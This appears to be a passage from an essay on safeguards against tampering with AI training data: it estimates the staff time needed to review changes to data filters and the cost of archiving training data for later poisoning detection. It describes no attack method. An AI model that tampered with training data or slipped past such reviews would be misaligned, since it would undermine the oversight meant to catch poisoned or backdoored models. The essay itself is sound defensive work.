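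Davidson's argument that AI will speed up the engineering is convincing for the work of building these controls, but less so for the work of using them. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a day, five of which affect data filters or training code, and two people each spend 15 minutes reviewing each of those five. The reviews take two and a half hours of staff time a day. If agents increase the number of changes eightfold, matching the growth in code merged by a typical Anthropic engineer, the reviews take 20 hours. The company could let AI systems do the reviewing, but then the author and the reviewer may have the same fault. It could also allow fewer changes, for instance by freezing the filters during a training run.

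Faster engineering may also come too late for the models that companies are training now. However, storing the training data is cheap enough for companies to start immediately. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes, which would cost $8,000 a month to store at a monthly rate of $20 per terabyte. Companies could then search the archive with detection methods developed later. Ensuring that all training data is recorded is a greater burden, because researchers lose the freedom to try a new dataset without telling anyone.
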